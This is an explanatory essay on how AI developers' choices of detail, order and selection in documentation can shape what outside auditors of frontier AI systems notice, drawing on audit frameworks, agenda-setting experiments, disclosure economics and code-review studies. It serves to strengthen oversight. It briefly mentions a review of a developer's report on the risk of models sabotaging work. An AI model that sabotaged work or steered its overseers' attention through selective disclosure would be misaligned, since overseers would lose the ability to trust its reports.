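# How Developers' Control over the Detail and Order of Documentation Affects What AI Auditors Notice

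## What AI auditors are given to read, and who writes it

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system or the company that builds it. A qualified party gathers evidence on whether the company's claims are accurate and whether its practices meet some standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses roughly this definition and distinguishes two activities within an audit. Verification means confirming a particular claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or an organisation. The auditee is the organisation being examined, which in this field is usually the developer of a large general-purpose model. The auditor is the outside person or body that examines it.

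Auditors often begin by reading documents, most of them written by the developer being audited. Before the auditor tests anything, the developer has decided how much detail to give about its systems and results, what to put first, and which records to hand over. Those decisions may affect what the auditor notices.

### Who audits, and what for

AI auditors do not come from a single profession. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares six kinds of firm that could check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, its published policy for managing catastrophic risks. The big accounting firms know how to run a compliance review and handle secrets, but they know little about the most capable models. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know those models well but, at the time of the paper, had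 never run a compliance review. The other candidates were consultancies, small AI audit firms, security testers and law firms. Pairing an accounting firm with an evaluator would fill the most obvious gaps but make it less clear who is accountable.

A developer can also set up an internal audit team that reports to its board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, see continuity and secure access as the main benefits and doubt among outsiders as the main drawback.

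Governments now want outside auditors too. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the work. Illinois goes further by requiring developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. According to a briefing by the law firm Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the auditor must establish whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, how its internal controls and governance work, and where it has materially departed from the requirements. The developer must then publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within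 30 days. California and New York have comparable laws without the audit, so regulators there depend on what developers write about themselves.

A compliance audit can establish only that a developer did what its framework promised. Homewood and colleagues distinguish this from a review of whether the framework was adequate, and a company can fully comply with a weak one. An audit also does not hold anyone to account by itself. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, describes it as a source of information that other people have to understand and use, so whatever the auditor overlooked is missing for them as well.

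### Four kinds of information

The best-known document is the system card, a developer's published report on a model's abilities, risks, tests and safeguards. A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. Both draw on a much larger body of nonpublic evidence, which auditors see but the public does not. Homewood and colleagues sort all of this material into structural, procedural, operational and technical information, and Gomez and colleagues use the same scheme to ask what each kind can support.

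Structural information covers organisation charts, board minutes, policies, signed statements by management and the company's public output. It also includes system cards, although they are full of test results, because an auditor who has only the card has the developer's account of the tests and nothing to check it against. An auditor can conclude from structural information what the company intends and who is responsible for what, but it is weak evidence of behaviour. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies on file but left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

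Procedural information describes how the company means to carry out its policies. It includes process documents, internal reports, system documentation, approval emails and request tickets. An auditor can use it to judge whether a control exists and is soundly designed. METR relied on this kind of information when it reviewed OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI had tested whether someone could retrain the model to reach dangerous levels of ability, and METR examined the method of those tests and recommended changes, without testing the model directly. Such a review supports a conclusion about the method, but the auditor still has to take OpenAI's word for the results.

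Auditors get operational information from interviews, incident records, message threads, meetings they sit in on, and walkthroughs, in which they follow a piece of work from start to finish. Gomez and colleagues regard this information as the only way to detect a gap between the documented process and what people do. They cite Boeing's 737 MAX, where auditors found that staff systematically failed to follow written procedures.

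What auditors learn from interviews also depends on what employees choose to tell them. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may hold back because they fear retaliation, have a financial stake in a release or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. Some of what counts as operational evidence also consists of the company's own statements. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage work, Anthropic supplied written responses, interviews and answers to a checklist of assumptions. Gomez and colleagues note that METR's assurance rested mainly on those answers, and that METR directly inspected little of the sensitive evidence behind them.

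Technical information gives auditors their most direct evidence of how a system behaves. It includes the model, its test results, monitoring dashboards, system logs and, rarely, the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The developer still influences this evidence by choosing which events to log and which version of the model auditors can access. Brundage and colleagues point out that changing a filter, tool or hidden instruction can alter the risk even when the underlying model stays the same, so auditors who test one configuration may learn little about the one customers use.

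### Granularity, ordering and selection

For each of these kinds of material, the auditee makes three choices. Documentation granularity is how finely a document divides a system or result, from a one-line summary to individual records. Ordering is the sequence in which a document presents its contents and the prominence it gives them. Selection is which records, results or systems the auditor sees at all.

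In a hypothetical case, a developer sends its model 1,000 requests for help with breaking into computer networks, 800 in English and 50 in each of four other languages, and counts the refusals.

- As a headline, the result is that the model refused 97% of harmful requests.
- As a table with one row for English and one for everything else, it is 99% and 89%.
- The raw records are 1,000 transcripts. An auditor who sorts them by language finds that 20 of the 30 failures were in Swahili, where the model refused just 30 requests out of 50, or 60%.

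The headline, the table and the transcripts are all accurate, but an auditor who reads only the headline will probably move on. One who reads the table may ask about its second row, and one who sorts the transcripts will have a finding to report.

The developer controls order by choosing where the table goes, such as at the start of the chapter on misuse or in an appendix after twenty pages of better results. Selection is harder to see. Suppose the developer had also run the requests as longer conversations, in which the user asks again after a refusal, and left that test out of the file. The auditor could read all 1,000 transcripts closely and still find no sign of the missing test.

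More detail does not always help the auditor. Reading the transcripts from a single test at two minutes each would take 33 hours, most of a working week. A script or an AI analysis tool could sort them by language in seconds, but somebody would first have to think of doing that. A developer that supplied the transcripts without a table might hide the Swahili result about as well as one that supplied only the headline.

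### Why limited time matters

The detail and order of documentation matter mainly because auditors have little time. An auditor with unlimited time could read everything in any order, though the selection of material would still matter. The lightest audits that Brundage and colleagues describe typically last a few weeks, and reviewers' fees generally rise with the hours they spend, so the client has a reason to keep audits short.

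Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. Five auditors working for three weeks, for example, have about 600 hours between them. At one minute per document, they could open 36,000 of the million, under 4%, and would need some way to choose them. The obvious guides are the developer's index, summaries and suggestions about where to start.

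Chiodo's remedy is to give auditors access to staff, who can tell them where to look. He was responding to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for embedded assessments, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a developer. But asking staff where to look gives the developer back some control over what auditors examine.

Developers can leave out what an auditor needs without intending to mislead. Anyone who summarises a thousand transcripts in one sentence must drop nearly everything, and will tend to keep what mattered for their own purposes. An engineer who summarises a test for a release decision wants to know whether the model passed, while an auditor may need to know where it failed.

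Brundage and colleagues write that auditors can easily examine what is most legible instead of what bears most on risk, and often do so without meaning to. They call the result an abstraction error, in which someone mistakes a sound finding about one part for a finding about the whole. For example, an audit might establish that a company's flagship product is well controlled but miss an internal tool with far wider permissions. They do not measure how often auditors' attention is misdirected in this way. By their argument, though, even an honest developer could steer an audit if its tidiest documents describe its safest systems.

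### The four AI Assurance Levels

How much these choices affect the outcome depends on how much the auditor takes on trust from the company. Brundage and colleagues grade audits partly on this basis, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). In the table, black-box access means seeing only a model's inputs and outputs, white-box access means also seeing its internal workings, and grey-box access lies in between. The costs are Brundage and colleagues' rough estimates.

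| Level | Typical length | Access to models | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with some extras such as the model's written reasoning | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, with samples of training and testing logs | $1 million or more |
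| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs and checks on the hardware | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors take the company's formal statements largely at face value. They can catch dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documentation, but not gaps between the documentation and actual practice. The audit therefore largely reflects what the developer chose to summarise, put first or leave out. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at this level.

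AAL-2 auditors still use the company's documents to save time, but they base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. They rerun a sample of the developer's tests, interview staff in several departments and check that the model under audit is the one the company has deployed. Auditors at this level should detect cherry-picked test results. They still have to trust that the sampled areas represent the rest and that nobody is actively deceiving them. In the invented case, an AAL-2 auditor would have a good chance of finding the Swahili failures but would be less likely to learn about the test the developer left out.

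At AAL-3 the auditor gains the power to choose what to examine, which can be any system, process or decision. The auditor also verifies every material part of the developer's safety case, its structured argument that a system is safe enough. At this level the auditor trusts that the monitoring works and that at least one of the several audit teams is honest and competent. AAL-4 assumes a well-resourced company that will cheat wherever it can. Brundage and colleagues list selective disclosure among the things an AAL-4 audit should detect, and the remaining trust is mostly in well-studied cryptography.

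In January 2026 they judged that only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year, given investment in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. With great uncertainty, they thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. An auditor who follows that recommendation will still depend to some degree on the developer to learn what there is to examine.

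## How the choice of detail and order can direct attention

Political scientists have studied for decades how people who select and arrange information influence which issues an audience treats as important, as distinct from what it concludes about them. They call this agenda-setting. Most of their evidence concerns the news, but a developer's documentation team makes much the same choices about selection, detail and order as a news editor, and both write for readers who cannot see the events for themselves.

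### News coverage and what audiences think important

In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw (1972) interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked the voters which issues concerned them most, regardless of what politicians were talking about, and compared the answers with how much the voters' news sources covered each issue. The two rankings nearly matched, with a correlation of about 0.97. McCombs and Shaw suggested that readers judge an issue's importance from the amount of information in a story and the story's position, which would correspond to the level of detail and the order in a developer's documents.

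Most later comparisons of this kind found correlations of 0.5 or more. But a correlation cannot establish whether editors influence their readers or the reverse. Editors may give space to whatever readers already worry about, and a war or a riot will alarm both.

*Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs* (Iyengar, Peters and Kinder, 1982) tested whether news coverage of a problem makes viewers more concerned about it. The researchers paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, $20 each to watch a newscast on four consecutive days. Participants believed they were watching the previous evening's news, but the researchers had altered the real broadcasts by cutting some stories and splicing in others from an archive. Participants rated the importance of eight national problems before the first broadcast and again 24 hours after the last.

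In the first experiment, 13 people saw 18 minutes of stories about weaknesses in American defences over the week, and 15 people saw none. Defence rose from sixth to second place among the eight problems in the first group and stayed where it was in the other. A second experiment, with 44 people in three groups, produced similar results for two of the three topics. Defence rose from sixth to fourth among those who saw stories about it, and pollution rose from fifth to second. Extra stories about inflation had no effect, probably because participants had already rated it 18.5 out of 20.

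The change in rank makes the effect look larger than it was. On the underlying 4-to-20 scale, the two groups in the first experiment ended about 1.7 points apart after adjusting for their starting scores. The groups were also very small. All the insertions were in the middle of the programme, so the experiments tested the amount of coverage and the selection of stories, but not the effect of putting a story first.

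Iyengar and colleagues also looked for an effect they called priming, in which a problem that gets a lot of coverage becomes the standard by which people judge something broader, in this case President Carter's performance. In the second experiment, viewers' opinions of Carter's record on defence correlated with their overall opinion of him at 0.88 if they had seen the defence stories and at 0.53 if they had not. The first experiment gave weaker and less regular results. If auditors respond the same way, one who has just read forty pages on how a developer prevents cyberattacks may judge all its safety work largely by how well it prevents cyberattacks.

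King, Schneer and White (2017) ran a much larger experiment outside the laboratory, described in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*. They recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets, 33 of which took part in the main trials. For each trial, a group of two to five outlets agreed to write about a subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration or water. The researchers picked two similar consecutive weeks and randomly chose which one the articles would appear in. They ran 35 trials between October 2014 and March 2016 and counted Twitter posts about the policy area in each week.

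About three extra articles per trial led to 13,166 extra posts over the week. King, Schneer and White report this as a 62.7% rise relative to an average day's posts, but relative to a whole week's posts it is 10.4%. The effect was strongest on the first day, at 19.4%, and had gone by about the sixth. It was similar for men and women, for Republicans and Democrats, and in every region. Because the timing was random, this is the best evidence of cause in the literature on news agendas, but the researchers measured how much people said in public rather than what they noticed. Some of the increase may have come from people replying to one another, and such replies would add less in an audit team of five.

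Getting people to attend to a subject is easier than changing their opinion of it. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with the German news site Focus Online and about 15,000 participants, covering crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity. The experiments randomly varied whether people read true or false news. What people read had a large effect on their factual knowledge but approximately none, at least in the short term, on their political attitudes or policy preferences.

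Some participants read the same material presented as sponsored content, which outsiders pay to publish without editorial checks. The sponsored version affected their knowledge only slightly less than ordinary news did. The experiments compared true stories with false ones, so they do not measure agenda-setting. But they give some reason to doubt that auditors can protect themselves simply by remembering that an interested party wrote the document.

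### The order of votes

Control over an agenda can also change what a group decides. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Plott and Levine (1978) describe a large flying club to which they both belonged. The club had to choose the size and make-up of its aircraft fleet by majority vote at one meeting, and members disagreed strongly about the few hundred options that remained after earlier discussions. Plott and Levine designed a sequence of votes that led the club to the kind of fleet they wanted. They then tested the method on committees in a laboratory. They concluded that, within some range of circumstances, a person can control a group's decision through the agenda alone, but they did not know how wide that range was.

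Suppose a club has three equal factions and must choose between options A, B and C. One faction prefers A to B and B to C, another prefers B to C and C to A, and the third prefers C to A and A to B. Two of the three factions therefore prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the club votes on A against B and then puts the winner up against C, it will choose C. If it starts with B against C, it will choose A. Whoever writes the agenda can pick the result by deciding which option enters last, without changing any member's mind.

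People who have this power tend to use it. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy let the chairs of laboratory committees choose the order of a known series of proposals, and the chairs arranged it in their own favour. Committee members did little to punish them, partly because the chairs were more likely than other members to return a favour. Members also traded votes in ways that favoured the early proposals.

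An audit team with ten days might go through the developer's list of topics in order, deciding whether each deserves a day. If the team says yes to ten of the first fifteen topics, it will have no days left for the sixteenth, even if every member would have ranked that topic in the top three after seeing the whole list. Reading the full list before allocating any time would remove most of this effect.

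### How far auditors resemble these audiences

Television viewers in New Haven are a poor model of an auditor. They watched in small groups, chatted with their neighbours and seemed to pay only sporadic attention. An auditor reads for a living, expects the author to have an interest in the outcome and can ask the author questions.

Iyengar and colleagues found evidence that such habits help. In the second experiment, they asked viewers to write down their thoughts about each story they remembered, and counted the objections, such as one viewer's complaint that a reporter had no evidence linking toxic waste to lung disease. The more objections people made, the less the coverage raised their estimate of the problem's importance, with a correlation of −0.40. People who knew the most about politics objected the most. Remembering more of the stories made no significant difference to how much people's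 estimates changed, so the protection came from arguing with the broadcast rather than ignoring it.

Another difference is that the viewers said how important a problem was, whereas an auditor has to find out whether something is wrong. Someone who thinks a topic is minor can still spot a mistake in it.

However, the viewers who resisted had followed politics for years and had their own sources. An auditor may know a great deal about language models but almost nothing about a particular developer's internal tools, for which the developer is the only source. Being able to ask questions is less useful when nothing in the document suggests the right one. Iyengar and colleagues attributed news editors' choices to routine, internal power struggles and commercial pressure, and saw little room for deliberate political aims, whereas a developer has a direct stake in what its auditor concludes.

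The news experiments therefore make it plausible that documentation influences auditors, but they cannot show by how much. Experiments on professional reviewers more closely resemble the auditor's situation.

### What a reader can infer from silence

Economists have asked whether hiding information can ever work against a perfectly rational reader who knows that the writer is self-interested. In the best-known argument, which Paul Milgrom published in 1981, it cannot.

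Suppose developers run a safety test on which every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Each developer can reveal its true score to the auditor or withhold it, but cannot forge one. If every developer withheld its score, the auditor would assume the average, 50, so any developer with a score above 50 would gain by revealing it. The remaining scores would then lie between 0 and 50, and the auditor would assume 25. Developers with scores above 25 would now gain by revealing them, which would lower the auditor's estimate for the rest to 12.5. This would continue until only a developer with a score of 0 had nothing to gain by revealing it. Economists call this process unravelling. The auditor learns every score without having to compel disclosure, because it assumes that any developer withholding its score got a 0.

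The argument works only if the auditor knows the score exists. A developer may have nothing to report because it never ran the test, and it may be unable to prove that. *Strategic Withholding and Imprecision in Asset Measurement*, by Bertomeu, Cheynel and Cianciaruso, builds on the standard models of this situation (Dye 1985; Jung and Kwon 1988), in which readers are unsure what information the other side has.

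The safety test can be extended to show what happens. Let q be the probability that the developer never ran the test, and put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer will reveal any score above some cut-off t and hide the rest. At the cut-off, it makes no difference to the developer whether it reveals t or keeps quiet and lets the auditor assume the average for silent developers. So t must equal that average:

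t = [q × ½ + (1 − q) × t × t/2] ÷ [q + (1 − q) × t]

The numerator adds up the scores of developers without a test, who average ½, and those of developers hiding a score below t, who average t/2. The denominator is the share of developers who are silent. The solution is t = √q ÷ (1 + √q).

If there is a 25% chance that the developer never ran the test, the cut-off is 33 on the original scale. A developer can hide any score below that, and even an auditor that reasons perfectly will treat its silence as a score of 33. Half of the silent developers are hiding a bad result, and the auditor cannot tell them from the half that never ran the test. Even if the chance is only 1%, a developer can hide scores below about 9.

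Omissions are easiest to interpret when everyone knows what a report should include. If a developer reports four parts of a standard five-part test, an auditor can reasonably assume that the missing part went badly. But if the developer leaves out an unusual test that one of its own teams devised, the report looks the same as if nobody had run the test. Once the auditor can find out which tests were run, the conditions for Milgrom's argument hold again, even before the auditor sees any results.

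Bertomeu and colleagues also consider how precise a measurement should be when managers can choose to withhold it, a question close to that of how detailed documentation should be. They find that imprecision can reduce withholding. One possible reason is that a rough figure groups bad results with middling ones, which gives the manager less reason to hide it. In their basic model, less precision never raises the firm's value and often lowers it, because the firm has to make its own decisions with worse information. If an auditor demands finer detail, a developer may respond by withholding more, and the auditor may not see what was lost.

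### Limiting the developer's choice

Developers usually disclose only some of what they know. Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, asked how much freedom a party in this position should have to choose what it reveals. They showed that, under certain circumstances, restricting that choice makes disclosures more informative and leads to better decisions.

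A made-up case illustrates how a restriction can help. A developer has run ten tests and will show the auditor one. Half of all models are safe and pass each test 90% of the time. The other half are unsafe and pass each test 50% of the time.

| Who chooses the test | Chance that a safe model's developer can show a pass | Chance that an unsafe model's developer can show a pass | Probability that the model is safe, given a pass |
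|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, from all ten | Almost 100% | 99.9% | 50% |
| The developer, from two that the auditor names | 99% | 75% | 57% |
| The auditor | 90% | 50% | 64% |

When developers can freely choose which test result to show, almost every developer can find a pass, so seeing one leaves the auditor at the 50% they started with. The auditor sees the same result in every row of the table, but it is stronger evidence when the developer has less freedom to choose it.

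Fishman and Hagerty's result holds only under certain circumstances. It may not hold if the developer knows that one of the ten tests is far more revealing than the rest, because an auditor who doesn't know this could easily name a useless test in advance. Restricting the developer's choice makes most sense when the auditor understands the options about as well as the developer does.

In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) analyse a listener who can check only one thing. In one of their examples, a job applicant describes his performance in two previous jobs. The employer wants to hire him if his average performance was good enough, but has time to interview only one former employer. The applicant knows how he did in both jobs, wants to be hired regardless and will say whatever helps.

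Suppose performance in each job runs from 0 to 1, all combinations are equally likely, and the employer should hire anyone whose two scores add up to at least 1. An employer who ignores the applicant, checks the first job and hires anyone who scored at least ½ is wrong a quarter of the time. The error rate is the same if the applicant reports both scores and the employer checks one at random. If the employer instead lets the applicant choose which job to check and requires a score of at least ⅔ in it, the error rate falls to one sixth. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule does better.

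The proof compares applicants in groups of three. Each group has one applicant who deserves the job and two who do not. One of the undeserving applicants has the same score as the deserving one in the first job, and the other has the same score in the second. Whichever job the employer checks, one of the undeserving applicants could claim the deserving applicant's scores and pass. Under any rule, the probabilities of a mistake about each of the three applicants therefore add up to at least one. By dividing the possible applicants into such groups, Glazer and Rubinstein find the smallest error rate that any rule could achieve.

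It can therefore be sensible for an auditor to let the developer pick the evidence, provided the auditor holds that evidence to a higher standard than evidence the auditor picks. Similarly, the employer asks for ½ from a job he chose himself and ⅔ from one the applicant chose.

Random checks work better for other kinds of claim. In another of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, a lawyer argues that two witness statements contradict each other, and the judge has time to investigate one witness. If each witness might truthfully say any of ten equally likely things, a random check leads to the wrong decision 5% of the time, while the best rule without randomness does so at least 9% of the time. Neither statement alone gives any information about whether the two contradict each other, but a lawyer who invents a contradiction must misreport at least one of them and does not know which one the judge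 will investigate.

The opposite claim, that two things are the same, is harder to check. When there are three or more equally likely possibilities, looking at only one of the two things doesn't help, and the listener does best by rejecting the claim outright. Developers often need an auditor to accept a claim like this, such as that the model version they tested is the one they released. An auditor would normally consider a match much more likely than it is in this example, so rejecting the claim outright would be excessive, but confirming it still requires examining both versions.

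If there are two things to check, the best rule errs at most a third of the time, whatever the claim and however likely each possibility is. An auditor who rejects every claim is wrong only about the true ones. An auditor who checks one of the two things at random catches a false claim at least half the time, because the speaker must have misreported at least one of them. If exactly a third of claims are true, both methods err at most a third of the time. Rejecting every claim does better than that if fewer are true, and checking at random does if more are.

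### Twelve components and three close looks

Glazer and Rubinstein's listener knows in advance what there is to check. An auditor often learns this from a list the developer wrote, which gives the developer another way to affect the result.

Suppose a system has 12 components, one of which is faulty. The auditor has time to examine three closely, and a close look at the faulty one always reveals the fault. If the file lists all 12 components but gives no clue about which is faulty, an auditor who picks three at random will find the fault 25% of the time.

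Now suppose the developer groups the faulty component with five others under one heading, such as "supporting services", and lists the other six separately, making seven headings in all. An auditor who picks three headings at random, and then one component under each, has a 3/7 chance of picking the group's heading and a 1/6 chance of then picking the faulty component, so the overall chance of picking it is about 7%.

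| How the inventory presents the components | How the auditor chooses | Chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 separately | Three at random | 25% |
| Fault merged with five others, six listed separately | Three headings at random, one component under each | 7% |
| Fault merged with five others, six listed separately | Three components under the largest heading | 50% |
| All 12 separately, fault last | From the top down | 0% |
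| Other 11 merged, fault listed separately | Both headings, at least one component under each | 100% |
| Other 11 split into three entries each, fault in one entry | Three entries at random | 9% |

Order matters most when the auditor works from the top. The chance of finding the fault is then 100% if it is in any of the first three places and zero if it is last. Changing the level of detail can raise or lower the chance. Merging the other 11 components into one entry leaves only two entries, so the auditor is certain to find the fault. Splitting each of those 11 into three entries produces an inventory of 34 entries that looks more thorough but reduces the chance to 3/34, about 9%.

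The auditor does the same amount of work when components are merged. Under the seven headings, each of the six separate components has a 43% chance of a close look and each of the six merged ones has a 7% chance, but the average over all 12 is still 25%. If the developer merged components without knowing where the fault was, and the fault was equally likely to be anywhere, merging would not change how well the auditor did on average. The auditor misses more faults when they tend to occur in the parts that the developer describes least. For example, a subsystem that nobody has maintained for two years is likely to have a one-line description and is also more likely than most to have a fault.

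An auditor who suspects this could spend all three looks under the largest heading. That raises the chance of finding the fault to 50% in the merged inventory, but the chance drops to zero if the fault is in one of the six separate components. It is safer to ask how many components each heading covers, number all 12 and draw three at random. The layout then makes no difference, and the chance is 25% again. No method can guarantee a higher chance against a developer who knows how the auditor chooses. With only three looks, the 12 components' chances of being examined add up to at most three, so at least one component has a chance of 25% or less. A developer who knew the method could arrange the inventory so that the fault was in that component.

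A real audit would have clues, such as incident reports or a nervous engineer, and an auditor with good clues should do better than one choosing at random. A sensible plan might be to use two looks on the most suspicious components and choose the third at random from the other ten. That would leave a 10% chance of finding a fault that produced no clues.

All of these methods work only if the inventory lists every component. If the developer leaves out the faulty one, even an auditor with time to examine the other 11 will find nothing wrong.

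## Evidence that order and detail change what expert reviewers find

Programmers routinely review one another's code before it goes into a product, reading the changed files and commenting on anything that looks wrong. Like an auditor, the reviewer has limited time and did not choose how to arrange the material. Popular tools such as GitHub list the files alphabetically, which lets researchers study the effect of order in a setting where authors rarely try to hide anything.

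### The last file in a code review

*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) tested whether reviewers miss more bugs in the files they reach last. The researchers asked 106 people, 72 of them software developers, to review five short files online. They secretly planted one bug in the first file and a different one in the last, then swapped those two files for about half the participants.

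One bug was in code that calculated discounts. Customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should have received 10% off, but the code gave level 2 customers no discount. The other bug was in code that calculated shipping costs, where a missing instruction made British customers pay two surcharges instead of one.

| Bug | Reviewers who found it in the first file | Reviewers who found it in the last file |
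|---|---|---|
| Discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Shipping | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The odds of finding the discount bug were 64% lower when its file came last. The difference for the shipping bug was in the same direction but could easily have been due to chance. Across both bugs, reviewers found 60 of the 106 bugs in first files and 42 of the 106 in last files.

Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet 73% did not think the discount bug's position had affected whether they found it, and 76% did not think so for the shipping bug. Auditors who feel unaffected by a document's layout may therefore be wrong.

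The participants had little at stake, since their only reward was a $5 donation to charity. Professionals whose names will appear on a report might concentrate for longer. But Fregnan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real work. Across 219,476 sets of changes from 138 open-source projects, files later in the order received fewer comments, even after allowing for the size of each change and the number of people commenting.

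Fewer comments do not necessarily mean more missed bugs. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) looked for missed bugs in 330,343 sets of changes from 182 projects. They counted a file as having a missed bug if the next change to it was part of a bug fix. By this measure, reviewers missed bugs in 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of files in thirtieth. The correlation between position and missed bugs was only 0.02.

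This measure is crude because Rahman and colleagues identified bug fixes by searching programmers' notes for words such as "fix" and "error", and they could not tell whether the bug already existed during the earlier review. The comparison also mixes position with size, since only a very large set of changes has a thirtieth file. Size seems to matter more than position. The rate was over 60% for sets of two or three files, 35% for sets of ten and over 59% for the largest sets.

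Reviewers can also ignore the order in which changes are listed. Rahman and colleagues cite research by Bouraffa and colleagues in which 44.6% of reviewers didn't follow alphabetical order, often because they started with the largest changes. This may partly explain why position was only weakly related to missed bugs in everyday work.

The number of files had a clearer effect on attention. Each extra file reduced the odds of a comment on any given file by about 8.7%. At that rate, ten extra files would reduce the odds by 60%. A developer who gives auditors a hundred extra routine documents may therefore draw attention away from the important ones, wherever they are in the list.

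Pointing out one problem does not necessarily distract reviewers from others. Fregnan and colleagues describe an experiment by Spadini and colleagues, who showed reviewers a comment about one bug and expected them to look for similar bugs and overlook different ones. This did not happen, but the comment did remind reviewers to look for a kind of bug they usually ignored. So a developer who admits to one flaw early in a document may help the auditor find more like it.

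### Seeing the client's figure first

Financial auditors often test a client's reported figure by making their own estimate and comparing the two. The test is circular if they base the estimate on the client's figure. In 1982 Kinney and Uecker reported an experiment in which audit seniors seemed to do this. Their judgements were consistent with anchoring, in which people start from a number in front of them and adjust it too little. Kinney and Uecker also found anchoring when the seniors drew conclusions from samples, and American standard-setters used those results when they wrote their standard on audit sampling.

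The American standard on estimates of this kind requires the auditor to develop them. Bell and Wright (1997), in *When Judgment Counts*, explain that research on anchoring led to this wording. But auditors usually have the client's figures when they make their estimates.

Pike, Curtis and Chui (2013), in *How Does an Initial Expectation Bias Influence Auditors' Application and Performance*, tested whether anchoring stops auditors from finding errors. They recruited 59 senior auditors from a Big 4 accounting firm, with about four years' experience on average. They adapted a real audit in which the client reported a gross profit of $20.0 million, which was $1 million too high because managers had not properly adjusted standard costs to match actual costs.

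All 59 auditors received background information and three years of past accounts, and estimated the current year's gross profit. Of these, 31 could see the reported figure when they made their estimate, and 28 saw it only afterwards. From then on, everyone had the same material. The researchers told them that their manager wanted the rise in profit investigated, and gave them five possible explanations with the result of an audit check on each. Two explanations were innocent and three involved an error.

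Of the 31 auditors who had seen the figure first, only 4 (13%) chose the correct explanation, compared with 15 of the 28 who had made their estimate without it (54%). Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

The correct gross profit was about $19.0 million, and the reported figure was $20.0 million. Auditors who saw the reported figure before making their own estimates averaged $19.7 million, slightly closer to the correct amount than the $18.1 million average among those who worked without it. But an estimate that close to the reported figure gave them little reason to doubt it. They rated it 6.5 out of 10 for reasonableness, compared with 4.3 among the other auditors, and then gave more weight to the innocent explanations.

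They also made less use of the best evidence. Six of them ranked the check on the true cause as most relevant, but only two of the six chose that cause. Among the auditors who had estimated without the figure, 16 ranked that check first, and 14 of the 16 chose the true cause.

Of these experiments, this one gives the strongest reason to think that a document's author can affect what an auditor finds. Both groups ended up with the same evidence, and only one of the explanations was right. But the sample was small, and in a real audit perhaps nobody would have asked for an investigation. Pike and colleagues note that in earlier studies, auditors with anchored estimates requested extra information roughly as often as other auditors. The damage may therefore come mainly from how auditors interpret what they find.

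A system card that opens with a 97% refusal rate puts its reader in a similar position to the 31 auditors who saw the profit figure first. An auditor could instead read the description of the model and its safeguards and write down a rough expectation for each language before looking at the results.

### When the last item counts most

Auditors often have to weigh conflicting evidence. To study this, researchers usually give them good and bad news about a client and vary the order. Ashton and Ashton reported five such experiments in 1988, using simplified cases. How far the auditors changed their minds depended on the order of the evidence and how the researchers presented it. News that contradicted an auditor's current opinion had more influence than news that supported it.

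That last result may explain why order matters. In a model by the psychologists Hogarth and Einhorn, people update their opinion after each new item, and items that contrast more with their current opinion change it more.

In a simplified example, an auditor starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a control works. Each piece of good news raises the estimate by a fifth of the gap between it and 100%, and each piece of bad news lowers it by a fifth of its current value. Two pieces of good news raise the estimate to 60% and then 68%, and two pieces of bad news then lower it to 54.4% and 43.5%. If the bad news comes first, the estimate falls to 40% and 32%, then rises to 45.6% and 56.5%. The same four items leave the auditor 13 percentage points more confident when the good news comes last, which psychologists call a recency effect.

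If all the news is good, order makes no difference in this model. If one item closes 20% of the remaining gap and another closes 50%, together they leave 40% of the original gap (0.8 × 0.5), whichever comes first.

Tubbs, Messier and Knechel (1990), in *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*, tested the model on more realistic cases in four experiments with 251 experienced auditors. As predicted, order had no significant effect when the evidence was all good or all bad. When the evidence was mixed, auditors who gave an opinion after each item gave more weight to the last items. Auditors who gave a single opinion at the end showed no significant order effect with two items, but did with four.

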